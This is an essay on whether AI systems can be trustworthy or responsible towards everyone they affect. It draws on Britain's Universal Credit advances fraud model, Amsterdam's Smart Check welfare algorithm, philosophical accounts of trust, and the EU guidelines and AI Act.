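# Can AI be responsible for everyone when people disagree about what deserves trust?

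## What trust and responsibility mean when applied to AI

Governments, companies and international bodies use the terms "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" for artificial intelligence that people can safely and fairly depend on. They apply these terms to systems as different as chatbots, medical tools and the scoring programs that public agencies use to choose whose paperwork to check. The people affected by such a system often disagree about whom to trust, for what reasons and by which values. Philosophers, computer scientists and officials disagree about whether one system can be responsible towards everyone it affects.

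### One benefit request, three points of view

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance and repay it later. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has run these requests through a machine learning model, a program trained on past requests to detect features that tend to go with fraud. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record of December 2025, describes the process. The model estimates the probability of fraud from the details of the claim. High-risk requests go to an employee, who reviews the evidence and decides whether to approve the advance. The department also sends employees some requests from a control group. Employees see neither the risk score nor whether the model referred the request. When a member of parliament asked in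 October 2026 how many claims AI had referred for investigation, the department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation".

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require every claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. It now wants to stop false claims without interviewing everyone, and by its own figures it has done well. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department's fairness assessment from July of that year, reports that the model was 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at finding fraudulent requests.

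Honest claimants want their money quickly and want the same treatment as everyone else. When the model flags an honest request and an employee approves it, the money typically arrives a day late, which can matter to someone with a bill due. The bigger worry is that the model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, yet staff turned down flagged requests from the two groups at about the same rate. The similar rejection rates may mean that a flag means the same thing for both groups, but non-UK nationals were still checked and then cleared more than twice as often, in proportion to their numbers. DWP found "minimal concerns of discrimination" but promised to retrain the model anyway. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, took up the nationality question and closed it with no further action in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions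 of Universal Credit* (2026). By contrast, Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that obtained internal documents, calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*.

Taxpayers may want fraud stopped and also want to know how much it costs to catch. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the journalist Sam Trendall (2026) reported an estimate by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that its Universal Credit anti-fraud model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 rejected requests. When asked, the department did not say whether that covered the cost of the tool. Some taxpayers would conclude that the model is not worth having, and others that a small saving with little trouble for most claimants is worthwhile. Many claimants also pay tax, so the same person may see the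 model as both a taxpayer and a claimant. The disagreement will probably outlast this model, since DWP is now testing another one to choose Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

### Trust and reliance

All three depend on the department, but that doesn't mean they trust it. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), started from the fact that nobody can always guard everything they value. Someone who travels, for example, has to leave their stamp collection and rubber tree with other people. Her first approximation was that trust is "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. Her second was that trusting someone means leaving something one values in their care.

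Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, later warned against taking "accepted" too literally. Trust need not begin with a decision like accepting an offer of marriage, and people can trust without having imagined a betrayal. This account fits the benefits case, since nobody chooses their benefits agency. A claimant who hands over her bank details without a second thought trusts the department in Baier's sense. Another claimant depends on the department just as much but does not trust it. She expects officials to look for reasons to refuse her, and applies because she has no other income.

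Reliance is thinner. Most philosophers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, think of trust as reliance plus some further ingredient, and they disagree about the ingredient. For Baier it was goodwill. For the political theorist Russell Hardin it was the trustee's own interest in keeping the relationship going, and others have proposed a moral commitment. Baier's way of telling trust from reliance was to look at how people react to failure: someone whose alarm clock breaks feels disappointed, while someone whose friend fails them may feel betrayed. Reliance, then, means depending on something because one expects it to work, with no thought of its goodwill or duties. Trust means a person's willingness to depend on someone or something while open to harm if it fails them. ("Something" is there because philosophers dispute whether anyone can trust a machine or only rely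 on it.)

This is close to the definition that most automation researchers borrow from the study of organisations. Peters and Visser (2023) quote that definition in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, describing trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control" them. Monitoring can replace trust, and past some point, the more one party checks the other, the less it trusts them. By checking for fraud, the department limits how far it trusts claimants, so trust in a benefits system concerns both whether claimants trust the department and whether the department trusts them.

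People also seldom trust anyone with everything. Hardin used the formula "A trusts B to do X", where A is the trustor and B the trustee; in Baier's version, A trusts B with some valued thing C. Karen Jones, whose objection appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, thinks a three-part formula leaves out a basic kind of trust that terror often undermines. Still, the formula helps separate the kinds of trust involved in the benefits model. An official trusts the model to rank requests by risk. A taxpayer trusts the department to keep public money from fraudsters at a sensible cost. A claimant trusts an employee to judge her request on the evidence, and the department to pay on time. Evidence that supports one of these kinds of trust may be useless for another. For example, the figure of 2.9 bears directly on the official's trust but hardly at all on the claimant's.

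### Deserving trust and getting it

Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is the trustee's quality of deserving trust. Peters and Visser adopt three components of trustworthiness from research on trust between people: ability, benevolence towards the trustor, and integrity, which means keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Because integrity is defined by what the trustor accepts, people with different principles can disagree about who is trustworthy. An official who applies a rule strictly has integrity to someone who approves of the rule, but perhaps not to someone who thinks it unjust.

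People's trust in something may not match how trustworthy it is, as Duenser and Douglas (2023) point out in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, though in a review of 172 papers they found that authors often used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. The Advances model could be trusted too little or too much. A claimant who has reported an illness might distrust it because she fears it will single her out. She would be wrong about that, because in 2024–25 the model flagged people who had reported an illness little more than a third as often as people who had not. A man of 60 might trust the model to be even-handed about age. His trust would be misplaced, because it flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, and the flags on the older group were correct only 0.58 times as often. The department cannot tell whether the model is even-handed about race or sex,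 because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions.

Neither claimant could easily have known these figures, so it would be odd to blame them for guessing wrong. Trust or distrust is warranted when it fits what the person has reason to expect, but even warranted trust can turn out badly. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how this happened in Amsterdam, where the city built a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The city left gender, nationality and age out of the model's inputs and tested it for bias. The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The team adjusted how much past cases counted in training until the difference disappeared, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, took the result as a reason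 to continue.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, had by then told the city to stop. "We distrusted it from the start," said Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member. In the 2023 live pilot, on nearly 1,600 applications, the model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed a closer look. It also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch applicants, roughly the reverse of the original bias. The city ended the project that November. De Koning had decent evidence for trusting the model, but it still failed. The council's members distrusted it regardless of the bias tests, because they thought the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

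### Three questions in one

"Trustworthy AI", as a policy label, means AI that meets a list of requirements said to make it deserve trust. The European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines contain a well-known list. Responsible AI is AI whose makers and users meet their duties to those affected and answer for the results. This definition puts the duties on people because, as Duenser and Douglas argue, an AI system may cause a decision but its developers bear the ethical responsibility, and talk of responsible machines can help them escape it. "Those affected" means everyone whose interests the system affects, whether or not they use it or agreed to it. In the British case, DWP staff are the users, while claimants and taxpayers are affected without ever using the model.

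Whether an AI system can be responsible for everyone depends partly on whose trust counts. Amsterdam's data protection officer, the city's Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved Smart Check when the city consulted them. If expert approval is enough, Smart Check had the trust it needed. If the people it would score have to trust it, the project was in trouble from its first meeting with the council, and de Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have been persuaded. In Britain, Trendall reports, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs parliament's Public Accounts Committee, has warned of AI tools that "without the public's trust, government is doomed to fail in this area". But the public includes both claimants and taxpayers, who want different things.

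Another is whose values set the standard. The figures for Amsterdam's first model, in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, are a good illustration:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged in the group | 39.60% | 33.33% |

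The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the measure in the top row and to Dutch applicants by the measure below it. The city chose to equalize the first measure because needless investigations do harm and it wanted to spread that harm equally. Someone who cared most that a flag mean the same thing for everyone would have chosen the second. Lighthouse Reports calls the choice "a question of values and context", and further testing of the model could not have settled it.

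The remaining question is what "responsible for everyone" would amount to. It has at least three senses.

A system is trusted by all if every affected person is willing to depend on it and on the people behind it. This is a fact about people's attitudes, which surveys can measure. Such trust is very hard to earn honestly, and a clever publicity campaign might win it for a bad system.

A system is acceptable to all if each affected person could accept it by their own values, even if they would have preferred another and plan to monitor this one. That seems unachievable in the Dutch debate. The auditing group Algorithm Audit would allow the profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, while Amnesty International and the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart want no AI in such decisions, so no adjustment to the model could have satisfied them. Doing without AI was not acceptable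 to everyone either. The city found in its own analysis that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and van der Vliet says her group had always called the old process discriminatory.

A system is answerable to everyone if those who make and run it owe every affected person an explanation of what it does, a way to challenge it and a remedy when it goes wrong. This does not require anyone's trust or agreement. A British claimant can appeal against a refused advance, but she can hardly contest a flag from the model, since the employee who handled her request does not know whether there was one. DWP has also withheld details from 17 fields of its transparency record because it says fraudsters could use them, so by its own account, protecting the taxpayer limits what it can tell the claimant.

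A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. People may all trust a system because nobody has found its faults. Amsterdam showed a fair amount of answerability when it gave journalists its code and test results, and when the official in charge explained in the council chamber why he had stopped the pilot, but the Participation Council distrusted the project throughout.

### How language models learn from people's choices

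Unlike the benefits model, which learned from the outcomes of past requests, chatbots learn in part from people's choices between answers. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score $r$. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$, so the wider the gap in scores, the more likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. If 60% of people choose $a$ and 40% choose $b$, a standard reward model gives $a$ the higher score and keeps no record of who preferred $b$.

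### The main answers

The debate over whether AI can be responsible for everyone has five main answers. Supporters of a common standard hold that some requirements should apply to every system, whatever else people disagree about. Critics reply that "trustworthy AI" has no settled meaning, so people can agree to it while wanting different things. Some philosophers say that only people and institutions can deserve trust, and that a machine can at most be reliable. Others argue that people with good reason to expect bad treatment are justified in their distrust and have no duty to overcome it. Some writers give up on agreement about values and look for procedures fair enough that even people who dislike a decision can accept it as legitimate.

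## The case for one standard for everyone

A driver can cross a bridge without knowing what its engineers thought about religion or taxes, and a patient can take a licensed antibiotic without sharing the regulator's politics. Specialists checked the bridge and the drug against published requirements and could have refused to approve them. People who agree on little else depend on both because they agree that the checks should keep them safe. Supporters of a common standard think AI can work the same way. In their view, if inspectors can establish that a system is safe, accurate, fair and open to challenge, it deserves the trust of everyone it affects, whatever else they believe.

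Part of the case comes from research on trust in large societies. In small communities, people mostly trusted those they knew. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) recounts that people can now trust strangers too, because licensing, auditing and law enforcement give strangers a reason to behave. Nobody can order people to trust, but authorities can enforce trustworthiness through contracts, audits and penalties. So a government has to set requirements, check that systems meet them and punish anyone who cheats, but it doesn't have to persuade citizens who disagree to trust each system.

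### The European guidelines

The best-known attempt to write the requirements is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). An expert group wrote the guidelines and received more than 500 comments on a draft it published in December 2018. The group said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical, and robust. It should be robust both technically and in its social surroundings, since a well-meant system can still do harm by accident.

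Seven requirements fill this in:

- **Human agency and oversight.** People can make informed decisions and keep proper control of the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety.** The system is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance.** Developers protect personal data and look after its quality.
- **Transparency.** Developers can trace and explain decisions, and people know when they are dealing with a machine.
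- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** Developers avoid unfair bias, make the system accessible to disabled people and involve those with a stake in it.
- **Societal and environmental well-being.** The system benefits people, including future generations, and does not damage the environment.
- **Accountability.** Someone answers for the results, auditors can examine the system, and people it has wronged can get redress.

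An inspector could apply much of this list to the British benefits model without taking sides between claimants and taxpayers. The model would do fairly well on oversight, because an employee reviews the requests it flags. It would do worse on transparency, because a claimant would struggle to find out whether it flagged her request.

The experts presented the seven requirements as grounded in fundamental rights that EU law already guarantees, not as their own preferences. From those rights they drew four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand and question what a system does). The requirements put those principles into practice.

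Basing the standard on rights helps the case, because rights are meant for people who disagree. Freedom of religion protects a Catholic and an atheist equally, without either having to approve of the other. Each has a reason to want the protection even when it helps someone they think is wrong, since they may need it next. A right also protects a minority from a majority, which a standard that followed public opinion could not do. Laux and colleagues report that, under the guidelines, certain rights, including human dignity, are absolute, and developers may not weigh them against other goals. Where developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, they should not go ahead with the system in that form. On this view, when Amsterdam's Participation Council objected that Smart Check affected citizens' fundamental rights, the city owed it an answer, however many residents wanted fraud stopped.

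The group also wrote an assessment list. Organisations tried it out in a pilot that closed in December 2019, and the final version followed in July 2020. Developers answer the questions to grade their own work, so others can't rely on the result very much.

### Agreement beyond Europe

A standard for everyone should have support outside Europe. In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The United States was not a member at the time. The Recommendation is based on human rights and dignity, and its ten principles include safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. It also rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

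The American counterpart came from engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation sets up responsibilities, works out where a system could do harm, tests for that harm and acts on the results. NIST describes a trustworthy system as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias under control. This list overlaps heavily with the European one, even though NIST started from risk and the Europeans from rights. But NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate.

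The fullest evidence of agreement is older than either document. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% published after 2016. Companies wrote 19, government agencies wrote 18, and the rest came from universities, professional bodies, charities, a union federation and others. The researchers coded each set for the values it mentioned, and five values appeared in more than half: transparency (73 sets), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

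The overlap between companies and the bodies that might regulate them is striking, but it has gaps. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. The United States and Britain produced 34 of them, while Africa and South America were represented only through international organisations. UNESCO's later vote partly fills that gap, since its members include most of the world's states. The rarely mentioned principles are more awkward for the European approach. Only 13 documents mentioned dignity, which the European experts treated as something that could not be traded off, and only six mentioned solidarity. Many organisations apparently wanted the same protections without giving the same reason for them. Supporters of a standard can accept that, because organisations can follow the same standard for different reasons.

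### When distrust is a mistake

If a system meets a good standard, anyone who distrusts it is mistaken about it. The claimant who fears that the Advances model will single her out for being ill is making this mistake, and if she doesn't ask for an advance as a result, she goes without money she could have had. Laux and colleagues accept that distrusting a trustworthy person or institution can be imprudent and, in rare cases, unjust. They also describe an experiment in which US residents were less willing to take a case to a court with an algorithmic judge, even though they recognised that it might be quicker and cheaper. If such a court were fair, people who avoided it would lose a remedy for no good reason.

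Supporters of standards treat this kind of distrust as an error to correct with evidence rather than pressure. A public certificate is one way to correct it, because most people will never read a fairness assessment.

The correction may not work. The British government began sending Parliament detailed annual reports on the use of animals in laboratories, hoping that openness would earn trust, but the reports seem to have increased mistrust of scientists and drug companies. People can also be reassured too easily. Japanese respondents were more willing to trust a care plan prepared with AI when told that a human was still involved, and Laux and colleagues warn that such an assurance might raise trust even when the human has little influence on the outcome.

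The standard is meant to make systems deserve trust, and neither finding counts against it. Both are reasons to doubt that certificates will settle public disagreement. Some people also have good reason, from experience, to distrust a certificate, and it may be wrong to call their distrust an "error".

### From guidelines to law

If there are only guidelines, developers can pick whichever list suits their business, which Laux and colleagues call "framework shopping". The EU responded with the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021 and became law in 2024. The Act sorts AI by risk, banning some uses outright, setting strict duties for "high-risk" systems, requiring openness about certain others, such as chatbots, and leaving the rest mostly unregulated. High-risk uses include employment, education, policing and access to essential public services. A system like Smart Check would probably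 fall under the last of these. The Act does not apply to the Advances model, because Britain has left the EU.

Most of the seven requirements have a counterpart among the duties for high-risk systems:

| Requirement in the guidelines | Nearest duties in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it |
| Technical robustness and safety | Manage risks throughout the system's life; reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security |
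| Privacy and data governance | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, on top of existing privacy law |
| Transparency | Keep logs, give users clear instructions and tell people when the system helps to decide about them |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Examine data for bias and take steps against it |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Little that is binding; mainly voluntary codes of conduct |
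| Accountability | Keep technical records, run a quality management system and assess the system before selling it |

The duties are general, so technical standards have to specify details such as how to measure "appropriate" accuracy and how much is enough. The Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that once they publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard has met the matching legal duties, which is called a "presumption of conformity". High-risk systems that pass their assessment carry the CE mark, which Europeans already know from toys and electrical goods.

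Much of it is still missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, sets out the timetable. The bans have applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including most of the transparency duties, took effect on 2 August 2026. A new ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026.

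The duties in the table are not yet in force. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them that summer, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products such as medical devices. So the part of the Act that most resembles the guidelines has no track record yet.

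One reason for the delay was the lack of standards. CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline of April 2025. Their next deadline, according to a Council of the EU timetable, was August 2026, but most of the standards were still unfinished in October. The exception is EN 18286, on quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October.

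EN 18286 describes how an organisation can set up and maintain procedures for its AI work. This is useful, but it is more a check on the organisation's procedures than a test of the AI itself. The harder standards are still to come, and their slow progress suggests that "shared and checkable" is a harder condition to meet than it appeared in the guidelines.

### The same words with different meanings

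The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the best-known objection to this kind of agreement in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019). Mittelstadt argued that people can all endorse "fairness" because the word is vague enough to hide their political and moral differences. He compared AI with medicine, which also works from a few broad principles. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and bodies that can discipline them. AI developers had none of these to the same degree.

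Jobin and colleagues supply the evidence for the objection in the same paper that found the overlap. The documents differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, what it applied to and how to carry it out. Calls for transparency variously meant publishing source code, explaining how a system used data, admitting its limits or disclosing investments. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations tended to want audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Responsibility was hardly ever defined, and the documents named developers, designers, institutions or whole industries as the ones who should bear it. Some of the demands also pull against each other. Developers need larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but people who want more control over their personal data may not wish to supply them. (Karoline Reinhardt's later review of guidelines found similar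 trouble with the word "trust".)

One reply from supporters is that vague words can still rule things out. People who disagree about what fairness requires can agree that a benefits model should not reject claimants for their religion, and people with different ideas of transparency can agree that a secret system with no appeal fails all of them. A standard can enforce what they agree on and leave the rest open. That seems right, and it matters a good deal to anyone such systems would harm.

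The other reply is that standards exist to turn vague words into definite tests. Law routinely does this with terms like "reasonable care", and the AI Act provides some of the enforcement that Mittelstadt found missing in 2019. This reply is weaker, because someone has to choose the test. Amsterdam's two measures of wrongful flagging gave opposite results for its first model. A standard that required one of them would be fully checkable, but people who cared about the other would still be overruled.

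Who writes the standards then matters, and so does whether outsiders can see how they are written. The joint CEN and CENELEC committee has a task group on inclusiveness, meant to bring in more of those with a stake in the result. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open.

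### Acceptable to whom?

Laux and colleagues argue that the AI Act confuses being trustworthy with posing risks that experts judge acceptable. They were writing about the 2021 proposal, which banned systems with "unacceptable" risks and required any risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable". A system that met this requirement could go on the market as trustworthy. But judging whether a risk is acceptable involves values as well as engineering, and the proposal left most of that judgment to developers, who want to sell the system. Its list of roles included providers, users, distributors and regulators, but not the people a system makes decisions about.

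They add that a system has to remain trustworthy after it is sold, which takes continuing checks, honest communication about failures and someone who holds the operators to account. Outside auditors could help, but the proposal let developers choose and pay them, so an auditor hoping for repeat business has a reason to be lenient. There is also little evidence that the law will produce the public trust it is meant to create. Laux and colleagues began with 541 papers on trust and public-sector AI, and none of the empirical studies they reviewed had participants from the EU.

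Defenders of the Act can answer that all certification depends on judgements of acceptable risk. Every medicine has side effects, and a regulator who licenses one has decided that patients should be able to take the risk. Few people conclude that licensed medicines are untrustworthy. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* defends the final law in a similar way. Certificates and CE marks stand in for trustworthiness, so that people who can't inspect a system can rely on those who have, and regulators oversee the certification. Unlike the proposal, the final Act also lets affected people complain to a regulator and, for many high-risk decisions, ask for an explanation.

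Another answer is to drop the claim about trust. *Beyond trustworthy AI* observes that the Act promotes trustworthy AI without setting an explicit goal for human trust. This could be a strength, though the Act's critics consider it a gap. A law can require systems to deserve trust and still let people decide whether to trust them.

The comparison with medicines still fails in two ways. First, a public regulator must approve a medicine before it goes on sale, but under the final Act the provider of an AI system for public benefits assesses its own system without outside review. Second, the patient who takes a drug is usually the one it might cure, and can refuse it. A benefits claimant bears the risk of being wrongly flagged, while much of the gain goes to taxpayers, and she cannot take her claim to another department. A developer who honestly judges that risk acceptable is still making the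 judgment on her behalf.

A certificate might have changed little in Amsterdam. The experts had already approved Smart Check, but the Participation Council objected to running such an experiment on benefit recipients at all. No test of the model's accuracy or bias could have addressed that objection.

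## The charge that trustworthy AI has no settled meaning

Officials who call an AI system trustworthy usually don't say who can trust it, what exactly those people would be trusting, what they would be trusting it to do, or on what grounds. Amsterdam's experts and its Participation Council could have answered these questions differently, so that "Smart Check is trustworthy" was reasonable in the experts' sense and false in the council's. Critics of the label think this happens constantly because "trustworthy AI" has no settled meaning, and that governments, companies and researchers seem to agree about it only because nobody has made them answer these questions.

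The lack of a settled meaning is awkward because the word is so widely used. *The Legal Life of Trust* (Angel, 2026) calls trust the "master concept" of digital governance. Privacy scholars appeal to it to argue for stricter duties on companies that hold personal data, online platforms have "Trust & Safety" teams that handle harmful posts, and policymakers now build their rules for AI around it.

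### Finishing the sentence

Hardin's formula for trust is "A trusts B to do X". *The trustification of AI* (Bareis, 2024) repeats the counterpart for trustworthiness, that B is trustworthy for A with regard to x. Both formulas leave open who trusts, who or what is trusted, and for what, as well as the grounds for trusting.

For Britain's Advances model, A could be an official, a claimant or a taxpayer, but policy documents often refer to "users", which leaves out the claimant.

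It is often unclear what people are being asked to trust when they are asked to trust AI. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (2022) separates trust in a technology, in the organisation behind it and in the structures around both, such as regulators and auditors. Most of the research it covers on fairness and transparency was about trust in the technology, though some researchers hoped that strong structures could make up for organisations that people did not trust. People can easily have one kind of trust without another. For example, a passenger may trust the aviation regulator and still refuse to fly with a particular airline. The European expert group combined these kinds of trust when it wrote that trust in AI concerns both the technology's properties and the "socio-technical systems" in which people use it.

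The task, x, matters because a system may do one task well and another badly. For example, a model that ranks requests by fraud risk could be useless for deciding how much money someone needs.

Grounds for trust can be test results, past dealings, a regulator's assurance or a belief that the people in charge mean well. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, a study of how people involved with robots think about trust, points out that people use "trustworthy" for technology that works, for a morally responsible operator, and for a company that has calmed the public's fears. Calming those fears is only evidence that people trust the company, and they might be wrong to trust it.

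### A hundred guidelines

Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, studied how published guidelines use the word "trust". Reinhardt pooled the documents from five earlier overviews, including one by Jobin and colleagues, and added others that those overviews had missed. The pool contained more than 120 documents, or roughly 100 without duplicates, mostly in English or another language in Latin script. Rather than starting from a definition, Reinhardt recorded who was supposed to trust, whom or what they should trust, and what would make it deserve their trust.

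The answers differed on every point. Some organisations wanted the public's trust, companies mostly wanted their customers' trust, and a few documents mentioned employees or doctors. The trust could be in a machine, its developers or AI researchers in general. No single principle was tied to trust throughout the documents, which attributed trustworthiness to transparency, reliability, safety, privacy, fairness, human oversight, obedience to the law, care for the environment and "economic growth and women's economic empowerment".

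Transparency has the longest list of citations in Reinhardt's review, at about two dozen documents. Jobin and colleagues had found it in a much larger share of the documents they reviewed. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many organisations wanted transparency without presenting it as what makes AI trustworthy.

Reinhardt concludes that "trustworthy" has become an umbrella term for everything people consider good. The polemical version of this charge is that the guidelines describe a "land of plenty", a mythical place where everything is available at once and nothing conflicts. In practice, principles conflict, since a developer cannot make the same information both fully open and fully private. Few of the guidelines explain which principle should give way, so a developer can follow whichever is convenient and still call the product trustworthy.

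The finding that no principle appears in every document is weak evidence that "trustworthy AI" has no settled meaning. If a hundred hospitals described what makes a good doctor, they would probably not all mention the same quality, but "good doctor" would still mean something. Some of the guidelines also barely mention trust. The lack of guidance on conflicts is a more serious problem, because those are the cases where people need to know what "trustworthy" means.

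Reinhardt also found that most guidelines treat trust as a means to something else, usually getting people to use AI. The Australian government's framework, for example, lists AI's potential benefits and presents citizens' trust as necessary for the country to enjoy them. Such documents present distrust as an obstacle to remove. They tend to omit that trust involves uncertainty, and that someone who knew exactly how a system worked would have less need to trust it. They also imply that developers can produce trust with enough effort, though people may still decline to give it. Reinhardt suggests that the real need may be for "institutionalized forms of distrust", such as binding standards and compulsory audits. On that reading, much of the AI Act institutionalizes distrust of developers, even though it is promoted as a way to build trust.

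The Act does not settle what "trustworthy AI" means. Bareis complains that the whole EU framework lacks a single definition of trust, and finds the result slightly circular, since AI is considered trustworthy because the EU has dealt with it. A developer's own declaration that its system conforms to EU standards becomes the chief mark of trustworthiness.

A defender of the Act could reasonably say that this matters little. Its articles on record-keeping, data and human oversight would bind developers just as firmly without the word "trustworthy", which appears in the binding provisions only in the statement of purpose and an article on voluntary codes. But then calling a system "trustworthy" gives the public no more information than saying it "complies with the AI Act", though it sounds much more reassuring.

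### Researchers disagree too

Academic research seems to have done no better than policy documents. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers from two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency). The review found 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that did most to define or measure it.

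The trustors were users in 20 papers, citizens in 12, and developers, designers, practitioners and public administrators in the rest. The researchers sorted the papers' ideas of trustworthiness into seven themes, some of which conflict. If trustworthiness depends on transparency, a system that nobody can explain falls short however well it performs, but the same system may pass if trustworthiness depends on reliable performance. Transparency appeared in 21 of the papers, while safety and reliability appeared in only three each, which is surprising given how prominent both are in the official lists.

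Many of the papers also confused trust with trustworthiness. A questionnaire about confidence measures trust, and a count of how often people follow a system's advice roughly does too, but neither shows whether the system deserves that trust. The researchers found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the measurements in 34 of the 43 papers, though elsewhere in the review they put the share at "nearly half". They call trustworthiness a "contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it".

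They also conclude that the field concentrates too much on technical precision. Their sample was bound to lean that way because, as Mehrotra and colleagues explain in the published version, they deliberately left out papers that discussed trustworthiness without measuring it, where philosophers and social scientists would be most likely to appear. Still, *Between map and maze*, a review of AI in healthcare with a different scope, points the same way. It judged that 66 of 82 publications ignored the social and technical system in which patients and doctors come to trust a tool, and that the other 16 treated trust as a relationship that develops over time.

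Some of this variety comes from academic training. In *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI* (Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, 2025), specialists from four disciplines each describe how their field understands trust.

Computer scientists break trustworthiness into properties they can measure, such as fairness between groups or resistance to attack. These measures can conflict, since a change that treats groups more equally may treat similar individuals less equally. Sociologists see trust as a way to act without knowing everything. They distinguish trust in a person from trust in an institution, since a patient may distrust a hospital but trust one of its doctors. Philosophers typically hold that trust requires the trusted party to be competent and willing, and the one who trusts to run some risk. They add that the trusted party must be able to answer for what it did, so they would speak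 only of relying on AI and keep the word "trust" for the people behind it. For lawyers working on the AI Act, trust is mainly something that is supposed to follow once risks have been reduced.

These are sketches by a few specialists, who admit that people within each field disagree. But they illustrate how a project can go wrong. An engineer who calls a benefits model trustworthy may mean that its error rates are acceptable, while a lawyer may understand that it meets the rules. A claimant who reads the press release may take the word as a promise that someone will treat her decently.

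### A dilemma about the word itself

Some philosophers go further and argue that once people choose a meaning for "trust", the goal of trustworthy AI is either incoherent or careless.

It is incoherent if trust depends on the trustee's motives. A person who lends a friend a car does more than estimate the chance of an accident. They assume that the friend wants to look after it, and not purely out of self-interest. Another theory holds that trust feeds on itself, because trusting people makes them readier to trust in return. The critics say that today's AI has no such motives and does not return anyone's trust, so engineers who try to build a system worthy of this kind of trust have set themselves an impossible task. (Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense".)

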